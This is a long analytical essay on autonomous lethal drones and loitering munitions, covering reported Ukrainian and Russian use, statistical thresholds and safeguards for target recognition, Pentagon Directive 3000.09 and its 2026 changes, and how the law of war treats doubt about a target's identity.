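According to Small Wars Journal, Ukraine's official position is that it does not field weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement. Niles reports in *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* that officials at the event where Kokhanovskyy spoke said AI helps to identify targets but people make the final decision. Tom's Hardware adds that the government was discussing looser rules with defence companies.

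Reports disagree about what the ban covers. Small Wars Journal describes a ban on AI in the final stage of any interception, whereas dev.ua and Tom's Hardware describe a ban on autonomous attacks against people. The narrower version fits current practice better, since both armies let software steer drones in the last part of an attack. It would also allow autonomous attacks on equipment, though a drone that recognises and attacks a truck will usually kill the driver too.

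Ukraine has kept testing systems that select their own targets. Mykhailo Fedorov, defence minister until the summer of 2026, told the New York Times that Ukrainian forces were trying them out in Russian-occupied Crimea. Meduza wrote in August that no one had reported deaths from those attacks. Ukraine also attacks Russian supply convoys with the Hornet, an American-designed drone that reportedly identifies targets by itself. Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* (2026) says the exact role of the drone's AI is very hard to establish, so a Hornet strike is not evidence that software made the final choice.

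Three days before the Zaporizhzhia deaths, Serhii Beskrestnov, a radio expert who advises Ukraine's government, said Russia had begun to use autonomous Molniyas there "en masse" (Levytska, 2026, *Russia begins mass deployment of autonomous AI-equipped drones in Zaporizhzhia*). Kramer calls the system experimental. Both descriptions may be accurate, since Russia often tests weapons by using them in quantity, but there is no public count of autonomous Molniyas.

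Russia has since used autonomous guidance over greater distances. Kryzhanivska (2026) reports in *Ukraine Drone Brief* that Russia struck Kyiv on 2 December 2026 with drones that had autonomous guidance. Some Russian designs can now find, select and strike targets without an operator, while others only navigate without satellites. A drone with "autonomous guidance" could be either kind, but this section concerns only those that select their own targets.

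The public record probably misses some attacks. Small Wars Journal points out that a drone with no data link leaves no operator's log or video. Investigators learned so much in Zaporizhzhia because several drones failed to explode and the module was unencrypted. Russia may not repeat those mistakes. Euromaidan Press reports that an autonomous Molniya shot down soon afterwards had a circuit meant to destroy it if somebody opened the cover.

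### Whether a front-line zone holds only combatants

Supporters of area-based attack can argue that only soldiers remain in parts of the front. Civilians have fled the ruined towns and drones strike almost anything that moves, so anyone still there is very likely to be fighting. The 2024 test looks like a good example because the drones flew only a few kilometres and a unit could have watched the area until minutes before launch. If everyone in the area was an enemy soldier still able to fight, attacking everything in it hit no wrong targets.

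Kramer also reports an argument that weapons with AI may be safer than artillery shells, which fall without detecting what they are about to hit. That is fair for a weapon that can hold back when it sees a child, but not for one that attacks everyone it sees. If one civilian is hiding somewhere in a square kilometre of fields, and a shell kills anyone within 30 metres, ten shells landing at random without overlapping have about a 3 per cent chance of killing that person. Ten drones searching the same fields would probably find and attack them.

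The assumption that all civilians have left is often wrong. *Killzone* (2025), a study by the Ukrainian human rights group Truth Hounds, covers about 400 kilometres of front line along the lower Dnipro river. In many settlements there, between 20 and 50 per cent of the pre-war population remains, within reach of short-range drones. Fighting on the Dnipro is less intense than elsewhere, so these figures don't describe a place like Chasiv Yar, but they show that being near the front line is poor evidence that a person is a soldier.

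Civilians may still be present in emptier areas. In November 2025 a Russian drone killed three civilians travelling on a motor tiller, a small farm machine, between two villages in Kharkiv Oblast, according to ZMINA's *Ukrainian soldiers document Russian drone strike that killed three evacuating civilians* (2025). Euromaidan Press' *Russian drone tracked moving car on Kharkiv road and killed man* mentions a 57-year-old hospital worker who died in a drone attack while walking along a road. The worker was the last resident of the border village of Tokarivka Druha, which a planner could easily have marked as abandoned.

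These attacks show that civilians were in areas that an army might treat as purely military. They do not show that autonomous drones hit civilians by mistake, because people piloted at least some of the drones. Even a small share of civilians matters when a weapon attacks anyone it finds. If one of the 20 people in an area is a civilian, a single attack on a random person has a 5 per cent chance of hitting the civilian. If ten drones each attack a different person at random, the chance that one of them attacks the civilian is 50 per cent.

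Civilians may also travel with soldiers. United24 Media's *Russian Molniya drone strikes journalist's vehicle in Kharkiv, wounding soldiers* describes an attack on a pickup carrying a journalist and several soldiers, 20 kilometres from the front. The pickup may well have been a lawful target, but a rule that counts everyone in the area as an enemy would wrongly include the journalist.

The strongest evidence against the defence is that a battlefield with no civilians still contains wounded soldiers, medics who come to fetch them and soldiers trying to surrender, all of whom the law protects. A successful attack can add to their number. If the first of ten drones wounds a soldier and a medic runs to help, the next drone finds two protected people within its set area and time window. The area held only lawful targets at launch, but the attack itself has changed that. The attacker's own soldiers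 may be there too, as prisoners or because the front line has moved.

Surrender depends on somebody noticing it. In May 2023 a Russian soldier in a trench near Bakhmut gestured to a Ukrainian drone that he wanted to give up. Its pilots saw him on their screen and dropped a note telling him to follow the drone, which led him to Ukrainian lines. When the ten quadcopters flew in much the same area a year later, nobody had a screen on which to see such a gesture. Their software might have recognised raised hands if somebody had trained it to, but a drone that attacks "everything it sees" would attack a surrendering soldier anyway.

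No public figures show how many wounded, surrendering or medical personnel are in such a zone at any moment, so nobody can say what share of attacks would hit them. The number may be small during a ten-minute flight over a trench and much larger during a long search after heavy fighting.

A human pilot with a clear view may still choose to kill civilians. Ukraine's Prosecutor General has documented more than 11,000 Russian attacks on civilians with piloted drones since 2024, including 2,010 in the first four months of 2026, or about 17 a day. According to Beskrestnov in RBC-Ukraine's *Deliberate strike*, Russian operators near the city of Pavlohrad saw that a bus was carrying civilians on 1 February 2026, attacked it anyway, and then struck the passengers as they got out. These are accusations by one side in the war, but the numbers are large. The soldier near Bakhmut lived because the drone's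 pilots could see him and were willing to let him surrender. Under an area rule without a video link, no pilot could have seen him or chosen to spare him.

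## Ways to make a weapon hold fire when it is unsure

A drone that no pilot is watching will spare a surrendering soldier only if its designers have built in a safeguard that makes it hold fire. Some safeguards require stronger evidence before an attack, and others restrict where, when and against what the weapon may fire. Each lets some real targets escape, so a commander under attack has a reason to loosen it.

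### A cap on false alarms

The Neyman-Pearson test described earlier caps the false alarm rate. The cap stays the same when a crew becomes more afraid of missing a target, so it prevents that fear from leading the weapon to fire at everything.

A cap that sounds strict for one object can be loose over a whole flight. The table is based on the bell-curve model, a road with 100 non-targets, and the assumption that errors on different objects are unrelated.

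| Cap on false alarm rate | Chance of at least one false alarm on the road | Hit rate at a d' of 3 | Hit rate at a d' of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | over 99% | 96% | 39% |
| 1% | 63% | 75% | 9% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 46% | 2% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 24% | 0.3% |

To cut the chance of any false alarm on this road to 1 per cent, even a weapon with a good sensor has to ignore about three quarters of the real targets.

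Suppose ten attack drones are approaching a base, and the base's gun has a d' of 3. With a 1 per cent cap it classifies seven or eight of them as targets, and with a 10 per cent cap nearly all of them. A commander who can see the drones coming, and knows of no friendly aircraft nearby, will want the looser cap. That is the right choice if the extra false alarms are birds, but if one is a friendly helicopter returning to base, the gun could kill its crew.

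The cap can also fail without anyone changing it. As with the base gun that kept its old threshold, if non-targets start to look more like targets and d' drops from 3 to 1, the false alarm rate rises from 1 to 37 per cent.

### Abstaining when the score is doubtful

Under an abstention rule, the system answers only when it is sufficiently sure. Suppose d' is 2 and targets and non-targets are equally common. A system that must always answer is right 84 per cent of the time. If it answers only when one of the two possibilities is at least 95 per cent likely, about 98 per cent of its answers are right, but it abstains on two thirds of objects. At a d' of 1, it would abstain on more than 99 per cent.

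Abstaining is most useful when it leads to better evidence. A drone with enough fuel can circle for another angle, or send the picture to an operator. A munition with no radio link and no time left can only attack or not attack, so abstaining has the same effect as raising the confidence threshold for an attack.

Designers also have to decide what happens if the operator does not reply. Patriot in automatic mode fires unless somebody stops it. If a system instead holds fire until the operator replies, a busy operator may let a missile through. A system that refers 200 doubtful objects an hour gives one operator 18 seconds for each, which brings back the weaknesses of hurried human approval. A commander who is short of staff might lower the required confidence to shorten the queue.

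The rule also needs honest scores. Software as overconfident as the US Air Force's experimental target recogniser would abstain far too rarely.

### Detecting unfamiliar objects

Besides finding the class that fits an object best, software can check whether the object resembles anything in its training data. In the earlier example, a combine harvester with raw scores of 3, 1 and 0 got the same 84 per cent confidence as an object with scores of 13, 11 and 10. One simple detector raises e to the power of each raw score, adds the results and takes the natural logarithm. This gives 3.2 for the harvester and 13.2 for the other object. If nearly all the tanks in the training images gave results above 10, the system can leave the harvester unclassified. Other detectors measure how far an image's internal features lie from those of the training images.

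Such a detector also makes errors, because some unfamiliar objects produce high raw scores. Many of the non-targets that matter most are familiar objects. A truck full of fleeing civilians looks like other trucks, so the detector is unlikely to flag it.

In a long war the detector will also reject real targets. A tank under a welded metal shed is unfamiliar until somebody retrains the software, and an enemy who realizes this can attach strange shapes to tanks on purpose. Once most of the tanks in a sector look odd, the commander has a good reason to switch the detector off, which also removes the safeguard against firing on harvesters.

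### Error bounds from test data

Conformal prediction is a family of statistical methods that can set a threshold with a known error rate, without assuming that scores follow a bell curve. Suppose engineers score 999 known non-targets and put the threshold at the tenth-highest score. If the next non-target comes from the same mix as the others, it is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. Its chance of scoring above the threshold is therefore 10 in 1,000, or 1 per cent.

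This guarantee holds only on average across non-targets. If one non-target in 200 is an ambulance, the weapon could declare every ambulance a target and still keep its overall false alarm rate below 1 per cent. Engineers can set a separate bound for ambulances, but they need enough ambulances to test on.

The guarantee also holds only if future objects resemble the test objects. A unit that moves to a new valley needs a fresh sample of local non-targets with checked labels. A retreating unit is unlikely to collect 999 of them and will probably keep the old threshold. Some versions of the method correct for a changed mix of objects, but engineers first have to estimate how the mix has changed.

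### Switching off when time, fuel or contact runs out

A weapon can also shut itself down by landing, crashing in an empty place or disarming its warhead. This stops it from searching for targets indefinitely in an area that has filled with other people since launch. Designers of single-use munitions should also prevent the threshold for attacking from falling as the battery runs down. In the search model described earlier, that would lower the chance of attacking the target by less than two percentage points.

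An enemy can't easily interfere with a timer, but the commander still sets it and will want to set it for longer if the target is late.

Loss of contact is harder to use as a trigger for holding fire. If a drone gives up whenever it loses its radio link, the enemy can defeat it with a jammer. Americans for Responsible Innovation calls jamming the strongest practical case for letting a weapon act alone, but says the risk of an unintended attack is also highest under jamming, since nobody can recall the weapon. An army can also avoid this safeguard by using a weapon that has no link to lose, such as the autonomous Molniya.

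### Ships, submarines and incoming missiles

Limits on target type, area and duration do not depend on the software detecting its own mistakes. In *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defence, describes how the United States has used such limits.

CAPTOR, a deep-water mine that the US Navy fielded in 1979, held a torpedo and a sonar that listened only for submarines and ignored surface ships. Work rates its risk of an unintended attack as extremely low, because there were no civilian objects at that depth and friendly submarines knew where the minefields were.

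Open sea makes discrimination easier partly because it contains few non-targets. Suppose a weapon with a false alarm rate of 1 per cent searches 160 square kilometres. On land with two non-targets per square kilometre, it would meet about 320 of them and have a 96 per cent chance of at least one false alarm. At sea, with one merchant ship per 100 square kilometres, the chance with the same software would be 1.6 per cent.

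The evidence is usually better at sea as well. A warship stands out against flat water, and most large merchant ships broadcast their identity. Very little else flies just above the waves at the speed of an anti-ship missile. The legal status of these targets is also stable, whereas a soldier on land can become a protected person by raising his hands to surrender. Still, allowing a weapon to attack only missiles does not help if it misclassifies an aircraft as a missile, as Patriot did in 2003.

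A limit on the area a weapon may search has to be looser when the target's reported position is older. Work describes the Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile, which flew to a ship's estimated position and, if it found nothing, searched the area the ship could have reached since launch. A ship moving at 30 knots could be anywhere in a circle of about 2,400 square kilometres after half an hour, and about 9,700 after an hour. An army that has lost its reconnaissance drones works from older reports, so it has to allow larger search areas to keep the same chance of finding the target.

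The Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System (LOCAAS) was an American loitering munition that could fly about 110 kilometres and then search 160 square kilometres for missile launchers. According to Work, it passed its tests, but defence leaders never fielded it because they worried about unintended attacks, especially as the search area or flight time grew. A data link would have let an operator check each target, but it would have made the weapon more expensive and given the enemy something to attack.

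### Three thousand clean trials

A designer who promises a low error rate has to demonstrate it. Suppose a weapon wrongly attacks a fraction p of the non-targets it meets. The chance that it makes no wrong attack in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which such a clean run would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n

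Thirty trials without a mistake therefore cannot rule out an error rate of nearly 10 per cent, and 300 cannot rule out 1 per cent. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials without a mistake, and meeting the strictest cap in the earlier table would take about 30,000. If the weapon makes one mistake in 3,000 trials, the upper bound on its error rate rises to about 1 in 630.

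Each trial has to present the weapon with a non-target, since a test against real tanks gives no information about false alarms. The trials also have to be independent, so 3,000 video frames of the same ten tractors would not count as 3,000 trials. At 20 realistic trials a day, 3,000 would take five months. Simulation is much faster, but simulated tractors may lack whatever confuses the software in the field.

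Even a perfect test run covers only the conditions the testers chose. Suppose 1 per cent of the objects on the battlefield are of a kind the tests never included. The tests put no limit on the error rate for those objects, so in the worst case the weapon attacks all of them, and the upper bound on the overall error rate rises from 0.1 to about 1.1 per cent. If 20 per cent of the objects are new, the bound is about 20 per cent. Five months of testing would then establish very little, although the weapon may perform much better than the worst case.

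Updating the software creates a similar problem. Retraining Maven overnight helped it recognise tanks in Ukraine, but a retrained model may make new mistakes, and testers can't run 3,000 field trials in one night. They can rerun old recordings in that time, which would show if the model had lost an ability but might miss a new weakness.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main American rules are in the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires realistic testing against an enemy who adapts. It also requires a weapon to complete its attacks within the time and area its commander intended. If the weapon can't, it must end the engagement or get more input from an operator before continuing.

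After a weapon enters service, its owners must watch for changes in the weapon or its surroundings that call for more tests. When they change the software, they must check that its safety features still work. They must also show that they can reprogram the weapon quickly using new data. These last two requirements conflict in a fast-moving war, because each quick update weakens the evidence from earlier trials.

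The directive calls for developers to minimise the probability and consequences of failures. It defines this as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's aims, and it expressly rejects achieving the lowest possible risk by never firing. It makes one senior official responsible for overseeing minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, but gives no numerical values.

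Autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again before fielding. These officials check, among other things, that the design accounts for risks to non-targets. A major change to the algorithms, targets or operating environment requires a new review. It is less clear whether a unit would need one if it cut its threshold from 0.80 to 0.40.

Several kinds of weapon are exempt from this review, including operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles and ships against sudden or massed attacks, provided they target equipment. The deputy secretary of defence can also waive the review for "urgent military need". These exceptions therefore apply in much the same circumstances that push crews to lower their thresholds. The weapon must still be tested in either case, but under a waiver officials don't check that the testing was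 good enough.

Semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only what an operator has selected, are exempt too. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* describes a borderline case. A brigade sends a drone swarm after a tank formation that scouts spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered by the time the swarm arrives. If the drones then search the area for individual tanks, it is unclear whether they are still attacking the group that a person selected.

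The directive does not apply to mines, so it would not cover a new CAPTOR. Human Rights Watch (2023) points out that the directive does not bind the CIA either, although the agency has used armed drones.

### Changes in 2025 and 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, which ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that this put the directive on a fixed revision cycle for the first time. The update was due by 3 September, so some of the 2023 requirements may no longer apply.

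The memorandum calls for reliable and controllable AI, standard testing methods within 120 days, and the removal of "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". An annual review could help keep the rules up to date with the technology, but 90 days is a short time to decide which barriers are unnecessary. Gallego (2026), a US senator, questioned whether anyone had sufficiently analysed the risks to American troops and asked how the new version would prevent friendly fire. He also warned that an adversary might deliberately trigger accidents in weapons the military had fielded in a hurry.

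According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), the defence act for fiscal year 2026 requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of any waiver under the directive. An earlier act requires yearly reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons through 2029.

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft that would go further, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). It would write the review into law, require fail-safe mechanisms for manual control, and make the military keep records of how its systems select targets. It would also create a repository of failures and near misses. Shootdowns are hard to interpret without denominators, which the repository could begin to supply. The draft relies on the Pentagon's operational test office to check that weapons work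 in realistic conditions, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two thirds.

Pressure for speed continued in November, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth reissued guidance meant to reform the lengthy process of approving counter-drone weapons (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). Faster purchasing leaves less time for thousands of trials, though it need not weaken testing.

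### How the rules have worked in practice

There is very little public evidence on this. According to a 2023 Breaking Defense report, the Pentagon said in 2019 that no weapon had yet needed the senior review, and it was unclear whether any had gone through it since. This could mean that the review discouraged risky projects, that the exemptions covered nearly everything, or that nobody had proposed the kind of weapon that would require it.

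Later that year, a Pentagon spokesperson told DefenseScoop that the department could not comment on the review of any particular weapon (*After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews*, 2023). In June 2026, DefenseScoop still called the department "largely unforthcoming" (*Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*, 2026). Outsiders therefore cannot compare approved weapons with rejected ones or find out what error rate the reviewers considered acceptable.

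Officials can also promise more human control than the written rules require. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports a Pentagon official's assurance that a human is always in the loop. The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", which a commander can satisfy through decisions made before launch. It does not require a person to approve or supervise each attack.

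Work sees the decision to cancel LOCAAS as proof that the American military will give up a promising weapon it thinks too risky. It is a good example, but the programme ended before the directive existed, and Work later held the post that can waive the review. Patriot is a less reassuring example, because the army took it to war in 2003 without fixing its unreliable system for recognising friendly aircraft.

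## What the law of war demands when a target's identity is in doubt

Unlike the Pentagon's directive, which binds only the Pentagon, the law of war binds every side in an armed conflict. A senior official can waive the review that the directive requires, but a commander who is short of time cannot waive the law of war. The law governs what attackers must check, what they must assume if they are still unsure, and when they must call off an attack. It sets no maximum error rate for a weapon.

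### The rules in Additional Protocol I

Most of these rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions and covers wars between states.

| Article | Rule |
|---|---|
| 41 | Nobody may attack a person who is, or should be recognised as, a prisoner, surrendering, or too badly hurt to fight back. |
| 48 | The parties must distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives. |
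| 50(1) | If there is doubt whether a person is a civilian, attackers must treat that person as one. |
| 51(4) | Attackers may not strike without aiming at a specific military objective, or use a weapon that they cannot aim at one or whose effects they cannot limit as the treaty requires. |
| 51(5)(b) | Attackers may not cause civilian harm that they expect to be excessive compared with the military advantage. |
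| 52(3) | If there is doubt whether a normally civilian object, such as a house or school, is helping the enemy's military action, attackers must presume that it is not. |
| 57(2)(a) | Planners must do everything feasible to verify the target, and must choose weapons and methods that minimise civilian harm. |
| 57(2)(b) | Attackers must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective or that the civilian harm would be excessive. |

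The presumption for people is wider than the one for objects. Article 50 covers anyone whose status is uncertain, but Article 52(3) covers only objects that normally serve civilians. Article 52(3) would apply to an unidentified minibus but might not apply to an unidentified tracked vehicle with a gun, though the attacker would still have to verify what the vehicle was.

An attacker who makes every feasible check meets the duty to verify, even if they still misidentify the target. According to Sari, the states that negotiated the treaty rejected a draft that would have made planners "ensure" that every target was a military one, because they thought this unrealistic. An attacker who skips a feasible check breaks the rule even if the target turns out to be a tank.

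The duty to suspend an attack exists because the planners' information may be wrong or out of date by the time the attack happens. A commander who launches a weapon that nobody can recall gives up most ways of complying with that duty, unless the weapon can detect such errors itself.

### States outside the treaty

Russia and Ukraine are parties to the Protocol, but the United States, Israel, Iran, India, Pakistan and Turkey are not. Those six states are still bound by customary law, the rules that states generally follow because they regard them as legally binding. Distinction, the ban on indiscriminate attacks and the main precautions, including the duty to verify targets, are widely accepted as customary. Most of the same rules also apply in civil wars under customary law.

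The presumption of civilian status is less settled. In earlier editions of its Law of War Manual, the US Defense Department denied that customary law contained such a presumption. Under the July 2023 revision, people who plan or decide on attacks must presume that a person or object is protected unless the information available at the time indicates a military objective.

An American commander therefore needs some information indicating that a person is a lawful target before attacking, and a lack of evidence that the person is a civilian is not enough. The manual does not specify how strong that information must be, but Sari notes that it rules out attacking a person only because he is a man of military age. By that standard, the check that Israeli officers described in the Lavender case, which mainly confirmed that the target was a man, could not by itself justify a strike.

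### How much doubt is too much

Governments and experts have described the required certainty in very different ways, as Sari's survey shows.

| Source | How certain the attacker must be |
|---|---|
| ICRC commentary, 1987 | Must seek more information even if there is only "slight doubt" |
| France and Spain | "Reasonable certainty" |
| Norway | More likely than not that the target is lawful |
| United Kingdom | Must give the benefit of the doubt only if the doubt is "substantial" |
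| United States | An honest belief in good faith, based on more than "mere speculation" |

Many lawyers reject the ICRC commentary's version as unrealistic because intelligence in war is rarely complete. Sari thinks it is a mistake to look for one fixed level of certainty, because the level required depends on the military advantage at stake and the harm a misidentification would do. This resembles the ratio of costs in the signal detection formula, although the law assigns no numbers to either factor.

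Courts judge an attacker by the information reasonably available at the time, not by what investigators learn later. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (Wood, 2026) traces this rule to the trial of German generals after the Second World War. One of them, Lothar Rendulic, had devastated northern Norway in the mistaken belief that Soviet troops were about to pursue him. The judges acquitted him on that charge because his belief was reasonable given what he knew.

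Under the same principle, the law can demand different things of two soldiers attacking the same trench. Wood compares an infantryman, who can hear a wounded enemy scream, with the pilot of a fast jet, who cannot. The pilot may lawfully fire in circumstances where the infantryman must not.

Judging commanders on the information available to them could reward ignorance when they use autonomous weapons, since a munition with a poor camera supplies less information than one with a good camera. But commanders also have a duty to choose suitable weapons, so the munition's poor view is a weak excuse if they could feasibly have sent a drone with a better camera and a live link. The available information also includes test results, so a commander who has read that the software is overconfident in snow cannot rely on its 90 per cent score there.

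### From a legal standard to a threshold

Only Norway's standard in the table translates directly into a number, a probability above 50 per cent that a particular object is a lawful target. A low false alarm rate does not guarantee that probability.

In the earlier example of a road where one object in 50 was a target, only 28 per cent of the objects that the weapon declared to be targets were real targets, so on average the weapon fails Norway's standard. It does even worse on borderline objects. When the threshold is at the midpoint between the two curves, a target and a non-target are equally likely to score exactly at the threshold. An object with that score therefore has the same 2 per cent chance of being a target as it had before it was scored.

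To meet the standard for every object it attacks, the weapon needs a threshold at which a target is 49 times as likely as a non-target to produce the score. This is the stricter threshold from that example, at which the weapon finds about 14 of every 20 targets. The law does not set "reasonable certainty" at 90 per cent, but if it did, the weapon would find only about 8 of every 20.

These calculations depend on knowing how many objects on the road are targets. A planner who has only guessed that number cannot show that the threshold meets any of the standards, even if engineers have measured the sensor accurately.

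### Time pressure and danger to one's own forces

Danger and time pressure can lawfully reduce how much an attacker must check a target. What is "feasible" depends on the circumstances, which Sari says include the risk to friendly forces and competing demands on reconnaissance aircraft. For example, a commander does not have to send a patrol across open ground under fire to look inside a truck.

But a missing check is not evidence that the truck is hostile. In the trial of Pavle Strugar over the shelling of Dubrovnik's Old Town, the judges did not accept a bare assertion that enemy forces might have been inside. They looked for credible intelligence about the target and found none.

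Danger may also lower the certainty required, but this is disputed. Sari's flexible standard allows it, because stopping an attack on one's own side is a military advantage. When Britain ratified the Protocol in 1998, it declared that the rules on doubt do not override a commander's duty to protect his troops. The Protocol's text contains no such exception, so a state that reads the rules more strictly could disagree.

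Even on the permissive reading, the danger has to relate to the object in question. A crew may be justified in firing on weaker evidence at a truck that speeds towards a checkpoint after several warnings than at a parked one. Heavy losses the week before do not make that truck more likely to be hostile, unless they give reason to expect an attack by truck. A crew that lowers its threshold for firing only because it is frightened is therefore hard to defend legally.

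Danger to one's own side is also a weaker reason to fire despite doubt when an autonomous weapon has no crew and nobody nearby depends on it for protection. If it waits for a better view, the army may lose only a machine. But sailors may die if a gun protecting their ship waits.

Sari does not think the law always requires a human to check the target. All else being equal, people must take part if they could feasibly verify the target with more confidence than the machine. But the commander may leave verification to the machine if human involvement would delay the attack so much that it lost nearly all its military value. Even then, the machine must be able to reach the required certainty, and the military benefit must outweigh the likely humanitarian harm.

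### Does distinction apply to the weapon or to the attack?

Human Rights Watch and other critics have argued that autonomous weapons cannot reliably distinguish lawful targets from unlawful ones. Wood replies that the rule of distinction governs attacks, and that the duty to distinguish falls on people. A bomb cannot tell a soldier from a civilian either, but it is a legal weapon because the person who drops it has to make that distinction.

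Wood also thinks the critics' definition is too broad to support their conclusion. It covers homing torpedoes, missiles that dive on radars and guns that shoot down missiles, none of which need to understand human intentions. The law also permits attacks that the attacker knows will kill civilians, if the target is military, the attacker has taken feasible precautions and the expected harm is not excessive.

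He applies similar reasoning to surrender. The treaty protects a soldier who "clearly expresses an intention to surrender", so a machine has to recognise outward signs such as raised hands rather than infer what the soldier is thinking. Where fighters wear no uniform, he suggests that a cautious program could treat everyone as a civilian until it had conclusive evidence that they were taking part in the fighting. He concedes that some forms of participation, such as acting as a lookout, are hard for a machine to detect.

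In *The Compatibility of Autonomous Weapons with the Principle of Distinction*, Winter (2020) concludes that using autonomous weapons with the technology available in 2020 would be unlawful. He argues that distinction requires observation, recognition and judgement based on an understanding of the situation. He thinks machines may already observe and recognise better than people, but that their judgement is far more limited.

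Wood and Winter agree on more than their conclusions suggest. Wood cites Winter's article to support his claim that machines can recognise uniforms. But Winter expects the weapon to supply the judgement, while Wood thinks a commander can often supply it in advance by choosing where and when to use the weapon.

Wood's answer is convincing for a warship, whose status will probably be the same an hour after launch, but much weaker for a person who may surrender while the weapon is in the air. Winter's conclusion could also become outdated, but better image recognition alone would not overturn it, because he already granted that machines were good at recognition.

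Wood cites a different objection, raised in Alexander Blanchard and Mariarosaria Taddeo's *Predictability, Distinction & Due Care in the Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022), that some autonomous weapons are so unpredictable that their use would be inherently indiscriminate.

Unpredictability is a separate problem from a high error rate. Suppose one weapon wrongly attacks 6 per cent of non-targets everywhere. Another wrongly attacks 1 per cent of them in 19 places out of 20 and all of them in the twentieth, so its average is also about 6 per cent. A commander can plan around the first weapon's errors, but may not know that the second is in a place where it attacks every non-target until it has started killing people.

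Wood replies that predictability is a matter of degree, and that a less predictable weapon has fewer lawful uses. *Reliability Standards for Autonomous Weapons* (2024) similarly treats reliability as a guide to where a weapon may be used, not as grounds for a general verdict on it. This works if testers can identify the conditions that cause failures, such as snow, and commanders can avoid them. If nobody knows the cause, good average performance offers little reassurance, because commanders cannot tell where the weapon is safe to use.

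### When verification has to be complete

Sari divides verification into four tasks. The attacker must gather information, assess its reliability, decide whether such a target is lawful, and confirm that the object about to be hit is the one that was checked. When an army launches a Harpy, people have already decided that enemy air defence radars are lawful targets. The weapon then confirms that a particular signal comes from such a radar.

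The ICRC holds that only humans may make the legal decisions, so humans must make them before launch for every strike the weapon might carry out. Sari counters that there is no specific object to check before launch. He argues that if a machine may never do this check, no autonomous weapon could be lawful, a position the ICRC itself does not hold.

He concludes that a machine may carry out part of the duty if it does so as well as the law requires of a person. In his view, a weapon that holds fire below a certain score is applying the presumption of civilian status. The question is whether a reasonable commander would accept that score as sufficient.

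The same timing problem affects the rule against excessive civilian harm, since nobody can weigh the harm from a strike without knowing what the weapon will hit and who is nearby. Sari describes three solutions. The weapon can send its data to a person, which takes time. Its software can weigh the harm, which he considers beyond current AI. Or the weapon can break off the attack whenever it detects a risk to civilians, which makes it less militarily useful.

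Wood and Sari both reject a blanket legal objection to autonomous weapons, but they understand an attack very differently, as one of Wood's examples shows. An enemy command centre in a city usually has five to ten civilians inside. A bomb would kill everyone there, while a small armed drone would kill the soldiers and three to five civilians, mistaking mops for rifles and telephone receivers for pistols. Wood argues that the target in both cases is the command centre, that the civilians' deaths are incidental, and that the law requires the attacker to choose the drone.

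The drone singled out a cleaner and shot her because it classified her as a soldier. If the duty to verify applies to each person the weapon fires at, as Sari's analysis implies, this looks more like a failed identification than incidental harm.

Wood's reading avoids forcing the commander to use the bomb, which would kill the cleaner and more of her colleagues. But it needs a limit on what can count as the target. If a planner could name an entire village as the target, the death of every villager the drone shot would count as incidental, and the presumption in Article 50 would protect nobody. The command centre is an easier case because it is itself a lawful target.

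### A weapon for warships in open sea

Suppose a navy sends a weapon to search 160 square kilometres of open sea for one class of enemy frigate. The area has an even chance of containing a frigate and contains 1.6 merchant ships on average. The weapon has a hit rate of 90 per cent and a false alarm rate of 1 per cent. About 97 per cent of the ships it declares to be targets will be frigates, well above Norway's standard.

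Under Article 49, most of the Protocol's targeting rules cover fighting at sea only if it may affect civilians on land. Customary law and the law of naval warfare impose similar duties where those rules don't apply. An enemy warship is a military objective by nature, and Wood points out that warships have no civilian counterparts that a weapon could reasonably confuse with them.

Before launch, the navy still has to check whether a neutral country has frigates of the same class in the area and whether a hospital ship is nearby. A frigate can also surrender, traditionally by lowering its flag, and the weapon may be unable to detect this. If the navy makes those checks and limits the weapon to a short search, this use is probably lawful.

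A weapon that attacks any vessel it detects after a warning to leave the area would be much harder to justify, since a fishing boat with a broken engine does not become a military objective by failing to leave.

### A weapon for any vehicle on a shared road

If an army orders a munition to strike any vehicle on a road that both soldiers and civilians use, the order is unlawful even before launch. Article 51(4) requires an attack to be directed at a specific military objective, and this one is not, because the munition's target profile includes civilian cars. Nobody verifies that a vehicle is a military objective before it is struck, or applies the presumption for civilian objects.

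If 10 tanks and 200 civilian vehicles on the road match the profile, about 95 per cent of the matches are civilian, and a better camera would not change that.

If the enemy uses a road to move supplies, the army could be justified in cratering an empty stretch of it as a military objective, but a family's car driving on the road does not become part of that objective. Judges at the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia reasoned similarly in the case of Dragomir Milošević, who commanded Bosnian Serb forces around Sarajevo. They held that the nature of a zone could not make the attacks there lawful, and that they had to examine who was targeted in each incident.

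Wood's defence of autonomous weapons does not cover this order either. He argues that an anti-tank weapon may be lawful even though it might mistake a bulldozer for a tank, but such a weapon is at least searching for tanks. The same objection applies to the drones in Ukraine that allegedly attacked everything they found, if civilians could have been in their search area.

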